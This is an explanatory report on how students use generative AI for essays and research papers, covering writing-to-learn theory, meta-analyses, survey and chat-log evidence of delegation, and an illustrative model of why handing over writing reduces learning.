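# Generative AI in student writing and the learning of reading, research and analysis

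## What are essay assignments meant to teach?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best-known example, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and students soon began using it and rivals such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for schoolwork. As of late 2026, these tools can search the web, read a stack of long documents and return a finished paper with footnotes in a few minutes.

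Schools and universities set essays and research papers in the belief that students learn by writing them. If the belief is right, a student who lets an AI tool do part of the work may miss part of the learning, and how much depends on what the assignment teaches. Researchers were arguing about what writing teaches long before chatbots. In the 1970s, some writing teachers held that writing down one's thoughts produces learning more or less by itself. Over the next two decades, reviewers found little evidence for this. Later evidence supports the more modest claim that writing usually helps somewhat, and that the benefit depends a good deal on how the student goes about it.

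### One history paper, step by step

A first-year university student might have three weeks to write a paper on why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. Historians disagree about the reasons. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that the sugar colonies were in decline and that abolition suited British economic interests. Seymour Drescher, in *Econocide* (1977), replied that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament acted, so the reader has to look for other causes, such as the mass petitions against the trade.

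Her teacher has no need of another account of 1807. The paper is an occasion for the student to do the things historians do.

| Step | In the 1807 paper, the student... | Skill it trains | What an AI tool can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing a question | narrows "abolition" to "Did economic decline cause the 1807 Act?" | Telling an answerable question from a topic | Propose a dozen questions and say which have the most material |
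| Searching | tries library catalogues, parliamentary debates and petitions | Choosing search terms; deciding what deserves an hour's reading | Run the searches and return a list with summaries |
| Reading | works through a chapter of Williams and a speech in Parliament | Following a long argument; noticing what its author takes for granted | Summarise either at any length and answer questions about it |
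| Taking notes | writes down the main points in her own words, with page numbers | Selecting and restating | Extract key points and quotations |
| Comparing sources | asks why Williams and Drescher judge the colonies' trade so differently | Weighing evidence; asking who wrote a source and why | Lay out the disagreement and offer a verdict |
| Choosing a claim | decides that decline cannot explain the timing | Committing to a position that the evidence can bear | Supply a thesis and the likely objections |
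| Outlining | puts her reasons in order and finds a place for the awkward facts | Structuring an argument | Produce the outline |
| Drafting | turns the outline into paragraphs | Building sentences; working out what she thinks | Write the whole paper, in her style if she supplies samples |
| Revising | cuts a good paragraph that does not support the claim | Reading her own work as a stranger would | Comment on the draft, or rewrite it |
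| Citing | ties each statement to its source | Keeping track of how she knows what she knows | Format the notes, or find a source for a sentence already written |

Few writers follow such a list in order. *The Work of Writing* (Galbraith and Baaijen, 2018) explains the model that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1980, which still shapes most research on writing. In that model, planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing can each happen at any moment. The student may be three paragraphs into her draft when she sees that the trade figures do not fit her claim, so she goes back to the sources and changes the claim. An AI tool that writes the draft therefore also removes some of the occasions for rereading and rethinking.

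Drafting also gives students practice in constructing sentences. Steve Graham, who studies writing instruction at Arizona State University, says in *Brain Activity Is Lower for Writers Who Use AI* (Schwartz, 2025) that students lose this practice when they ask ChatGPT to arrange their ideas into an essay, even if the ideas are their own. Talking in class does not replace that practice, because written language tends to use more complex syntax and a wider vocabulary than speech. He also thinks students need these skills to judge whether the AI's text does what they wanted.

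Comparing sources is the step most particular to history. Klein and Boscolo (2016) report in *Trends in Research on Writing as a Learning Activity* that researchers based their methods for teaching this step on studies of how historians reason about contested events. The researchers gave school students packs of original documents on a controversial question and taught them to read the documents critically and use them as evidence. In one such project, Susan De La Paz and Mark Felton taught a multi-step routine for reading historical documents, then a strategy for writing arguments. The results have been positive, but there are few studies.

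### Performance, learning and other terms

A good paper is weak evidence that its author has learned much. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, define learning as a relatively permanent change in comprehension, understanding or skill. During a course, a teacher can observe only performance, which they call an often unreliable index of that change. Pan and Bjork (2020), in *Mental Model of Human Learning*, name two marks of real learning, retention and transfer. Retention means that the knowledge lasts for weeks, months or years, and transfer means that the person can apply it to tasks unlike the ones in the lesson. The student shows retention if she can still explain Drescher's argument in June, and transfer if she can use what she learned from it to make sense of a disagreement between two economists about the minimum wage.

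Researchers who study AI distinguish performance, the quality of work done with help available, from learning, which is what the student can still do later without that help. They measure learning with an unaided test, meaning a test or essay done without AI. If a student gets an A for a paper on 1807 written with ChatGPT, the grade measures performance, and a teacher who wanted to measure learning could set an essay in an exam hall a month later.

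Delegation means having AI produce the work to be submitted, such as the draft, the argument or the answer. Explanatory use means asking AI to explain, question or comment while the student does the work. Some papers call delegation "automation" and explanatory use "augmentation". A student who asks AI for 2,000 words on abolition is delegating, while one who asks why Williams and Drescher disagree, and then writes the comparison herself, is using AI to explain. Many cases fall in between. For example, a student who requests an outline and drafts from it has delegated the outline but written the draft herself.

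Cognitive offloading is the use of anything outside the head, such as a list, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. People did it long before computers, and students do it when they take notes. Whether it hinders their learning depends on what the assignment is meant to make them practise. History students who use software to format footnotes miss little that their teacher cares about, but if a tool chooses their claim, they miss a good part of the exercise.

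A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the condition. A quasi-experiment compares groups that already exist, such as two classes, which may have differed from the start. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are and lets researchers compare effects across different tests. A gain of 0.2 SD moves an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile.

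### How writing could produce learning

The most influential account comes from the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who distinguished two ways of writing. *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition* (Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia, 1988) describes both. In one, knowledge telling, the writer takes a cue from the topic, recalls a matching item, checks that it is appropriate and writes it down. That item then serves as the cue for the next. The text can make perfect sense, because the writer's memory already has some order and the type of text supplies a structure, but the writer ends up knowing roughly what she knew before.

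In knowledge transforming, the writer works out what is true and what will convince a reader at the same time, and work on either problem keeps raising new questions about the other. Suppose the student wants to make her claim that economic decline brought about abolition more persuasive. She looks for a collapse in the sugar trade before 1807 and finds no convincing one, so she changes her mind about decline and then has to change her claim. If she had only been telling what she knew, she would have listed five causes of abolition in the order they occurred to her.

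*From novice to expert* (McCutchen, 2011) illustrates the contrast with recordings of people thinking aloud as they write. A seven-year-old writing about swimming spoke and wrote almost identical sentences. When she noticed that they all began with "My", she wrote the word on three lines in a row to start her next sentences. A newspaper's wine columnist, by contrast, talked at length about why one grape makes wines last and how technical he could be before he wrote a sentence. His skill slowed his writing because it led him to attempt something harder.

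Bereiter and colleagues tested the theory on 36 children from grades 4, 6 and 8 and six adults. All 42 planned an essay aloud on whether children should choose their own school subjects. The researchers rated the main point of each plan. At the lowest level it merely answered the question ("No, I don't think students should choose"). At the highest it was an idea of the writer's own, such as that the degree of choice should increase with age. They also checked each recording for six kinds of planning move:

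- searching for a main point
- narrowing the topic
- fitting material to the point
- asking whether everything hangs together
- choosing a structure
- reviewing the whole plan

People who settled for a lowest-level point typically reached it in about 15 seconds, while those with better points took more than six minutes. The lowest group used an average of 0.17 of the six moves, and the four people at the top averaged 4.75.

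That group had only four people, and the adults were volunteers from a university education course, so the effects of age, schooling and self-selection are hard to separate. But planning moves were also linked to better points among people of the same grade (a correlation of 0.49). In a second experiment, pupils who had written about an underappreciated occupation ranked three statements of their own essay's main point without the essay in front of them. The eleventh-graders' rankings agreed moderately with the researchers' (an average correlation of 0.56). The fifth-graders' rankings did not agree at all (zero), so the younger pupils seem to have made a point in their essays without ever aiming at one. Only eight pupils per grade did this version of the task, however.

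A student can thus write many essays but practise little. Bereiter and Scardamalia observe in *Surpassing Ourselves* (1993) that the poorer writers in their studies approached the task in ways that minimised their chances for growth. Even before there was software to help, students could avoid the hard part of an essay by knowledge telling.

Galbraith and Baaijen think this account is incomplete because it treats ideas as stored items that the writer fetches and then arranges. In their view, much of what we know is implicit, held in the strengths of many connections rather than as ready-made statements, and a sentence is a first attempt to put some of it into words. Writing that sentence changes what comes to mind next, so the writer discovers her position partly by drafting. They argue that good writing needs both this process and deliberate planning, and that the two conflict.

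The disagreement matters for a student who plans her own argument and has AI write it up. She has kept most of the valuable work if Bereiter and Scardamalia are right, but if Galbraith and Baaijen are right, she has skipped a stage at which her understanding would have developed. The evidence does not settle the disagreement. Klein and Boscolo report that David Galbraith's own tests of the theory were indirect, and that spontaneous drafting worked better for people who pay little attention to how they come across to others, while planning worked better for people who pay a lot.

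Memory research offers a second set of reasons to expect learning from writing. People remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read, a finding called the generation effect. Someone who sees "hot – c___" and supplies "cold" tends to recall the word better than someone who reads the complete pair. Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, adds that the learner must know enough to succeed. For example, stating in her own words how two historians disagree helps a student who has read both, but a student who has read neither will get stuck.

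Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory, which makes it easier to recall again. Wexler points out in *The Writing Effect* that the best-known demonstration was in effect a writing exercise, in which college students read an article, put it away and wrote down everything they could remember. When the same researchers tried this with fourth-graders, the children recalled 7% of the concepts, compared with 64% for the college students. The children did much better with support, such as having less to write. Wexler has a stake in the subject because she co-wrote a book promoting a method of writing instruction, but the poor initial result with young children is less convenient for her argument.

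Writing a research paper is an imperfect case of retrieval, since the student has her books open. But when she explains a source in front of her, she is elaborating, which includes thinking up examples and asking how and why. Wexler describes a more recent study in which elaboration alone improved retention and comprehension almost as much as elaboration combined with retrieval.

Generation and retrieval are examples of what Robert Bjork named "desirable difficulties," conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but strengthen later memory. Spacing is another. Students will usually remember more from three one-hour sessions with Williams, a few days apart, than from one three-hour session the night before the deadline. The title of Bjork and Bjork (2011), *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, sums up the idea, and the same pair's *Introducing Desirable Difficulties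 into Practice and Instruction* (2023) warns that such methods can run against learners' intuitions. Students can easily mistake smooth progress for learning. A research paper, spread over three weeks and full of obstacles, contains many of these difficulties almost by accident.

### What the experiments find

These theories predict that students who write about a subject should know it better afterwards. For a long time the evidence for this was weak. Klein and Boscolo recount that Arthur Applebee, reviewing the research in 1984, found few experiments and conflicting results. In 1993 John Ackerman found that essay writing had worked better than other activities in only half the studies he reviewed, and he called writing as a means of learning "at best an argument yet to be made".

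Meta-analysis, which pools many studies into one average, has since made the evidence clearer. *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement* (Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson, 2004) combined results from 48 programmes that added writing to ordinary teaching, from elementary school to college, and found a small positive effect on achievement. A reanalysis of the 48 results on the statistical data page *dat.bangertdrowns2004* puts the average effect at 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.13 to 0.31.

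The programmes' effects varied widely around that average. One study of 60 college students found a gain of 0.65 SD, and one of 34 middle-school students found a loss of 0.75 SD. Some of this variation is chance, which affects small studies more. But the reworked figures imply that even with chance removed, effects would range from about −0.2 to +0.7 SD, and roughly one programme in six would do harm. Programmes did better when they lasted longer and when they prompted students to reflect on their own understanding. They did worse in grades 6 to 8 and with longer writing assignments. The last result raises doubts about research papers, which are among the longest school assignments. Wexler's explanation is that writing already strains working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once, and that longer writing strains it further.

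*The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) is a newer and stricter analysis, limited to school students. It covered 56 experiments and quasi-experiments with 6,235 students and found an average gain of 0.30 SD (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.41), according to *Learning through writing* (2023), a summary by Clearing House Unterricht, a research-review group in Munich. The results were again mixed. According to Wexler, writing reduced learning in 18% of the studies, and the researchers could not say why.

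*Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023), the same group's table of results, gives an average effect of 0.21 SD for the 31 true experiments and 0.42 SD for the 25 quasi-experiments. Graham and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between a study's quality and its result, so the gap may be due to chance. Still, random assignment is the better design, and 0.21 is close to the figure from the 2004 studies. A cautious estimate of the effect of adding writing to a school unit is therefore between 0.2 and 0.3 SD.

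Some of the other differences are in the direction the theories predict. Writing tasks that required analysis and interpretation had an average effect of 0.36 SD, compared with 0.18 for tasks that only required recording information. The average was 0.40 for tasks with prompts to reflect and 0.15 for those without. Neither difference was statistically reliable, though the advantage for reflective prompts also appeared in the 2004 analysis. There is little evidence on history in particular, since only eight of the studies were in social studies (0.31 SD).

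Klein and Boscolo note that, across the wider literature, the type of text a teacher assigns makes little consistent difference to learning. Among students who write the same type, those who do the reasoning it calls for, such as comparing the two sides of an analogy feature by feature, learn more. A student who writes an argument essay without weighing any arguments will learn little about arguing.

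### How much could a student lose by skipping the writing?

Taken at face value, an average of 0.30 SD means that a typical student who did the writing would outscore about 62 of 100 classmates who did not, compared with 50 if she had not done it either. That is a real loss for one unit of one course, but these numbers don't suggest that delegating a few essays would ruin a student's grasp of the subject.

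The figure probably understates what is at stake, however, because Graham and colleagues included only studies in which both groups covered similar content for a similar time. In one of the biology experiments behind the average, 73 tenth-graders in four classes wrote a textbook-style article. Half of them then wrote a newspaper article as well, while the others copied from the board or filled in worksheets. The students who wrote twice scored 0.70 SD higher afterwards and 1.09 SD higher eight weeks later, though with only two classes in each group, differences in teaching could explain part of the gap. The comparison students were still studying biology, whereas a student who has AI write her paper and spends the evening on something else misses that study time as well as the writing.

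The tests also measured knowledge of the subject, such as what students remembered and understood about biotechnology or fractions, and whether they could apply it. They did not measure whether students could find a source, notice its bias or defend a claim against a good objection, and most of the table above consists of skills like these. A student could learn as much about 1807 from a good AI summary as from her own research, but she would get no practice in research.

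The largest gap is that these programmes lasted weeks or months, whereas students learn to write and argue over many years. In the planning study by Bereiter and colleagues, out of six planning moves, fourth-graders used an average of 0.25, sixth-graders 0.55 and eighth-graders 0.31, which shows no clear progress over four years of school. The adults used 4.33. Much of what separates a knowledge-transforming writer from a knowledge-telling one seems to develop after the age of 14, and a ten-week trial in middle school would have had almost nothing to measure. The 2004 data do show larger gains in longer programmes, by about 0.015 SD for each extra week, but programme length accounts for only about 5% of the variation between studies, and the trend can't safely be extrapolated to a whole education.

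These experiments also didn't include students who had never learned to write. The comparison groups went without extra writing for one unit, in one subject, and presumably carried on writing in their other classes. The averages therefore measure the effect of additional writing on students who already do plenty of it elsewhere. A student who delegates most of her papers, in every subject, from the age of 12 is in a different position, and no study of writing-to-learn from before ChatGPT included such a student.

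## How much of the work do students hand to AI?

Nearly all British undergraduates use AI for assessed work, but only about one in eight say they have put its text into an assignment unedited. It is easy to confuse the shares of students who use AI at all, who use it for graded work, and who submit text it wrote. Students who submit AI text have certainly handed work to AI, but so have some who never paste its text, such as those who take an argument from a chatbot and write it out themselves.

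### What students report

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, reports a polling company's survey of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. The company weighted the answers to match the student population, and the margin of error is about three percentage points. The survey found that 95% of students had used AI for some purpose that academic year, including for jobs and hobbies. When asked what they had "ever done" with generative AI in preparing assessed work, 94% chose at least one item from a list. Twelve percent said they had included AI text directly, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

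The 12% leaves out students who edited the text first. A quarter said they had generated text and edited it themselves before putting it into assessed work, and 17% had edited it with a digital tool. Respondents could choose several items, so the share who have handed in AI text in some form is between 25% and 54%. The question also asked whether students had ever done this, so a third-year student who pasted in one paragraph two years ago gives the same answer as one who has AI write every essay.

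American teenagers report less use. Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten do all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots' help. Another 44% used AI for "some" or "a little" of it, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), which gives the sample as 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. The total of 54% is up from 26% in 2024 and 13% in 2023, but the earlier surveys asked only about ChatGPT, so part of the rise may come from the broader question. These figures don't show how many teenagers handed in a chatbot's text, because someone who asks for an explanation of every assignment and then does the work could truthfully say that AI helped with all of it.

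The highest estimate comes from China, where about half of the roughly 27,000 secondary students in a study had begun outsourcing homework to AI by mid-2025, according to the newsletter Cognitive Resonance.

### What the logs contain

Surveys depend on students' memory and honesty, so some researchers have recorded what students type. Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, had 77 US college students use an online editor with a ChatGPT tab to write a short essay on automation. The software logged every keystroke, ChatGPT request and paste. Students were asked to treat the essay as a graded class assignment and could choose whether to use ChatGPT.

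Six of the 77 students never used ChatGPT. Twenty (26%) asked it for an entire essay, most of them by pasting in the assignment and adding little, and 15 (19.5%) submitted an essay written entirely by ChatGPT. Some of the others guided it closely. One student produced 641 words in 11 requests, telling ChatGPT which perspective to take and complaining that the conclusion was too whimsical, and 87% of the final text was ChatGPT's. The researchers call this "vibe writing". *NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same students, makes the recordings public and introduces a tool for replaying them.

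Students did not always use the AI's reply in the way their request suggested. One student asked for a full essay but pasted none of it and almost immediately began typing different text. Seven students who had asked only for ideas or information copied the reply into their essays.

These students had little reason to try hard, because nobody graded the essays and the reward was a one-in-five chance of a $10 gift card. Students who wanted to learn something, or feared getting caught, might well have handed less of the work to AI.

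In *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026) studied coursework from six writing classes they taught at Boston University. Students could use AI text for up to half of a submitted paper if they marked it in blue. Among the 50 students who shared their papers, AI had written 8.2% of the words, and 26 of them had used no AI text. In the chat logs, 18.6% of 290 requests were for ChatGPT to write something.

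Students who were being graded and had received a good deal of instruction used far less AI text than their generous allowance permitted. But they had chosen classes they knew would involve AI, the study relied on them to mark AI text honestly in blue, and their own teachers analysed the papers. The marking also left out small changes of style and grammar, although revision was the most common request in the logs, at 24.5%, so the true share of AI wording was probably somewhat above 8.2%.

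The largest set of logs comes from Anthropic, whose researchers examined 574,740 academic conversations that people with university email addresses had with Claude over 18 days. According to The Hechinger Report's account of the 2025 study, students asked Claude to create something in 40% of conversations and to analyse something in 30%. In almost half, they sought a direct answer with little back-and-forth.

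Each conversation is counted separately, so one heavy user can count hundreds of times, and the figures do not show that half of students delegate. "Creating" also includes computer code. Computer science students made up 38.6% of the users, The Decoder reports, although they are 5.4% of US students. The researchers also could not tell whether a set of multiple-choice questions came from a take-home exam or a practice test. The data cover only 18 days of an academic year. In newer data from Anthropic (2026), coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because of winter breaks.

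### Students report less drafting than they do

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) allows a direct comparison between logs and self-reports of AI use. In the experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, gave them a ChatGPT account already open on the computer, and kept the logs. About a week later, they asked the students what they had used AI for.

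| Use of AI | In the chat logs | By students' own account |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting | 29% | 17% |
| Editing | 23% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of all students who had access to AI, including the three in ten who did not use it. Students' answers about whether they had used AI at all were close to the logs, but their answers about what they had used it for were much less accurate. Self-reports captured about four-fifths of the use for explanations but only three-fifths of the use for drafting and editing.

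Students could forget a request or two in a week, but it is not obvious why they would forget drafting requests more than others. Students and researchers may also have meant different things by "drafting". Contractor and Reyes used an AI model to sort the logged requests, and a student who asked for one paragraph might not think of that as having AI draft her essay. Fear of punishment is a weaker explanation, since these students had explicit permission.

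Embarrassment may still lead students to underreport their AI use. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. Students put their peers' use about 30 points higher than their own. Kale thinks they are ashamed and do not want classmates to see them as dishonest or unable to do the work. KQED points out that students may instead be overestimating their peers' use, or that both may be true.

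A list experiment avoids that problem because nobody has to confess. Researchers give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as having used AI to cheat. Respondents say only how many of the statements are true of them, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who cheated. The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating, reports one such study of undergraduates in which the rate of AI cheating was almost three times the rate found by direct questions. The newsletter suggests that cheating is therefore nearly universal, since other surveys average 39%, but three times 39% is 117%, so the ratio can't carry over from one survey to another.

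The British figure of 12% is therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much. Scaling it up by the Middlebury ratio for drafting gives about 20%, but this is a rough guess, because having AI draft something is a broader category than handing in its text unedited.

### Which steps go first

Stephenson and Armstrong's list of AI uses runs roughly from help with understanding to finished text, and use falls toward the finished-text end. They also asked which uses students consider acceptable.

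| Use of AI for assessed work | Have ever done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Searching the internet | 36% | 39% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text and editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
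| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

Only the first item is clearly explanatory use. A student who has AI summarise an article may skip reading it, and one who takes her research idea or structure from AI has handed over a step her teacher probably wanted her to practise. By that standard, delegating part of the work is common even among students who write every sentence themselves. The American figures are similar. 48% of teenagers told Pew they had used AI for research and 35% for editing (Education Week, 2026), and about four in ten use chatbots to summarise articles, books or videos (Pew Research Center).

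The order appears different in the essay logs. Jelson and colleagues sorted requests using the Flower and Hayes model of writing, adding a category for requests that covered planning, wording and reviewing at once, such as "write my conclusion". Of the 77 students, 42 made at least one such request, 35 asked for help with planning and 34 asked for help with reviewing. Only 10 asked ChatGPT to put an idea of their own into sentences.

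Few students in this sample planned their own argument and let AI write it up, which is the case Bereiter and Scardamalia disagree about with Galbraith and Baaijen. Students who wanted AI to write text mostly wanted it to do the thinking too, and students who had worked out an idea were generally willing to write it up themselves.

In the Boston papers, about half of the text borrowed from AI was discussion, analysis or synthesis, and about a third summarised a source. Madsen Hardy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because academic papers consist largely of such passages. It also means that when these students did use AI's words, they often used them for the parts that take the most thought.

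### Why students hand work over

Students in the British survey most often gave practical reasons for using AI. Some 47% said that improving the quality of their work made them more likely to use it, 45% said saving time and 38% said instant support. Only 14% said they were more likely to use it because other students did, although some complained in their comments that classmates who used AI were getting better marks. Several said research was the slow part, and one was glad that AI helped with finding sources, which would otherwise have taken "hours upon hours".

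Students disagree about whether AI helps them learn. In the same survey, 19% gave learning more with AI as a reason to use it, and 20% gave learning more without it as a reason not to. A fair number of those who delegate work to AI may know they learn less that way but do it because they have a deadline.

Jelson and colleagues measured students' confidence as writers before the task. Less confident students sent more requests for help with wording and reviewing, but confidence did not predict all-in-one requests. Students who thought ChatGPT more useful made more all-in-one requests, and older students made fewer. At Boston, students writing in a foreign language did not borrow more from AI. It had written 5.2% of the words in their papers and 9.8% in everyone else's, though only 13 students were writing in a foreign language.

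Students who used ChatGPT only for ideas or for reviewing felt as much ownership of their essays as students who had not used it. This may be another reason self-reports of AI use are low, since students who consider an essay their own have little reason to think AI did part of it.

Unclear rules encourage some students to use AI and discourage others. No item on the British list was approved by more than 58% of students, and roughly equal numbers agreed (37%) and disagreed (36%) that their university encourages them to use AI. The risk of being accused of cheating made 42% of students less likely to use it, down from 53% a year earlier. Some students who had never used AI for an assignment still worried that a detector would flag their work.

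Students who use AI often seem more likely to cheat with it. In a large survey of US undergraduates that the Berkeley researcher Igor Chirikov discusses with Kapoor, 26% of daily AI users said they had used it to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. Frequent use may make students more willing to cheat, or students who want to cheat may use AI more often. Chirikov says the data already feel out of date.

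### Tools that do the whole paper

Students' use of AI has changed quickly. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 US undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024 and found an average of 45 sessions each, or less than one a week. In late 2025, about seven in ten British undergraduates used AI at least weekly just to find or understand ordinary sources such as textbooks and web pages. About 37% relied more on AI than on these sources, and 8% rarely used the sources at all.

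The tools have changed as well. The model in the 77-student study, GPT-3.5, could not search the web and sometimes refused to supply the statistics that students asked for, so a student who wanted real evidence had to find it herself. Some tools can now search, read and write a full cited report, so the student with the 1807 paper can hand over the search and the reading in the same request as the draft. Cognitive Resonance adds that companies now market AI agents directly to students. These agents carry out a task with little supervision, whereas a chatbot requires at least some exchange before it produces anything.

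AI tools that can produce a whole paper make the older measurements harder to apply. Surveys that list searching, summarising, structuring and drafting separately suit a student who decides at each step whether to get help. With these tools she may make one decision for the whole paper, and it is not obvious which boxes she should then tick. Researchers also learn less from counting requests, since a single request might be for a definition or for 3,000 words with footnotes. For teachers, a sound list of references used to be some evidence that the student had at least found the sources, but now the list can come with the draft.

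## Why would handing over an essay reduce learning?

A student who has AI write her paper on 1807 could learn less for four reasons. She spends less time and effort on the material. She gets no practice recalling and organizing it. She has fewer chances to notice what she has misunderstood. And working harder will no longer improve her grade.

All four problems can occur in one evening, so teachers can't tell from a poor exam result a month later which one caused it. The cause matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A student who has only lost time can make it up by reading more, but one who has lost practice needs to write something or answer questions from memory. A short unaided quiz may be enough to correct a student who overrates her own understanding. If the reward for working has gone, the teacher has to change what earns the grade.

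### Lost time and lost practice

The simplest explanation is that the student spends less time studying. If AI finishes the paper in five minutes and she goes out for the evening, she misses several hours of reading Williams and Drescher. Contractor and Reyes distinguish study time from "learning productivity", which is how much a student learns from a fixed amount of study time. AI could raise either one while lowering the other.

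Students who hand over an essay may learn less because they spend less time on the subject. To support this explanation well, researchers would need records showing that these students spend less time, and the learning loss would have to disappear when everyone was made to study for equally long. A laboratory experiment with a fixed session can't test this well, because students at home can stop when the essay is finished. At Middlebury, students had little else to do during the session, and those with AI access worked for about as long as those without it. For that reason, Contractor and Reyes don't conclude from the learning gains they found that widespread AI use would raise learning overall.

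Losing practice could reduce learning even if students spent the same number of hours studying. A student might read clear AI explanations of abolition for three weeks without ever having to explain it herself, and so miss the benefits of generation and retrieval. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same sources and the same amount of time, and have one group write an essay while the other studies a finished one. If practice matters, the writers should do better on an unaided test. Their advantage would probably be larger after several weeks than on the same day, because retrieval practice mainly helps knowledge last. Researchers could also test transfer by asking both groups to compare two historians they hadn't read.

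### Mistaking a clear answer for understanding

Students also discover what they don't know by writing. A student starts a sentence explaining why Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, can't finish it, and goes back to Drescher's chapter. Psychologists call this metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) divides it into monitoring (noticing that the explanation doesn't work) and control (deciding to reread the chapter).

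An AI draft already reads fluently, so students may be less likely to check it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in studies of AI use, in which instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially if they are new to a subject. In 2005, Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork found that people become overconfident when material feels fluent. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) uses this result to explain why students may give high ratings to the features of an AI tutor that teach them least.

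Researchers can test for an illusion of understanding by asking students to estimate their unaided scores and checking whether AI users overestimate more than others. The results so far conflict. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites an experiment in which students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot did not realise that they had done worse on the exam that followed. At Middlebury, students who had used AI were no more overconfident than the rest. Both groups guessed that they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly on a test a week later, but the average was 51%. However, Contractor and Reyes asked for these guesses after the test, when students had just seen how many questions they couldn't answer. An illusion of understanding would do more harm earlier, when a student is deciding whether to keep studying.

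AI can reduce how much students check their work only if they would have checked it without AI. *Self-Regulated Learning in Essay Writing* (2026) recorded secondary school students as they wrote online essays in two sessions. The students fell into three groups by how they combined reading and writing, and all three groups did little planning, monitoring or evaluation. Research that finds AI users do little checking therefore needs a comparison group of students without AI, who may also check little.

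### No reward left for working

Contractor and Reyes present a mathematical model of the fourth reason. In their model, a student divides her effort between research, which covers reading and searching, and writing, which covers drafting, editing and taking notes. Both produce knowledge. Writing also produces the essay, which is better if she knows more. She cares about both knowledge and the quality of the essay, and each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the one before.

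The numbers below are an illustration, chosen to make the sums easy, and do not come from the experiment. Call research effort *r* and writing effort *w*. Knowledge is *K = r + w*, and the quality of the essay is *Q = K + w*. The student counts a point of essay quality as worth twice a point of knowledge, and chooses *r* and *w* to make this as large as possible:

*K + 2Q − (r² + w²)/2*

The last term is the burden of her effort. A unit of research is worth 3 to her, 1 for the knowledge itself and 2 because that knowledge improves the essay. A unit of writing is worth 5, the same 3 plus 2 more because it also improves the essay directly. She does more of each until the added burden of another unit would equal its value, which happens at *r* = 3 and *w* = 5. This gives her knowledge of 8 and an essay of quality 13.

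Suppose AI writes the essay. Nothing she does can change its quality, so a unit of either kind of work is worth only the 1 point of knowledge it produces. She stops at *r* = 1 and *w* = 1, which gives her 2 points of knowledge. She might read a few pages and make some notes for her own interest.

The student may prefer to hand over the essay even if AI writes a worse one than she would. Say her own essay would have a quality of 13 and the AI essay has a quality of 9. She gives up 4 points of quality, worth 8 to her, and 6 points of knowledge, worth 6, for a total loss of 14. But the burden of her effort falls from 17 to 1, so she is better off by 2. She would break even with an AI essay of quality 8, or a lower quality if she also values the free evening.

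AI can also act as a tutor, which in the model increases what the student learns from each unit of research. If AI's explanations double that amount, knowledge becomes *K = 2r + w*, and there are four cases to compare.

| What AI does | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge | Quality of essay submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Writes the essay | 1 | 1 | 2 | Set by the AI |
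| Tutors | 6 | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Tutors and writes the essay | 2 | 1 | 5 | Set by the AI |

With a tutor and no delegation, the student does twice as much research as before, because she gets more out of each hour. If she also delegates the essay, she learns less than she would have with no AI at all, 5 points instead of 8. Tutoring alone would have added 9 points. Delegation removes 6 of those, because she no longer has much reason to use the tutor, and also the 6 points she used to learn for the sake of the essay. Good tutoring also makes delegation less tempting, since she now prefers to hand in the AI essay only if its quality is above 14, instead of 8.

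The model predicts that when AI takes over only the writing, the student's research effort also falls by two-thirds, because reading a chapter of Drescher no longer helps her get a better mark. Lost writing practice alone would not have this effect. The Middlebury logs contain a little evidence for the prediction. Students who had AI do the work for them spent about 32% less time on research than students who used it to explain things. But those who had it do the work were only 9% of the AI users, and they chose for themselves how to use it. They had also scored higher on the test before the session, so they may have felt less need to read.

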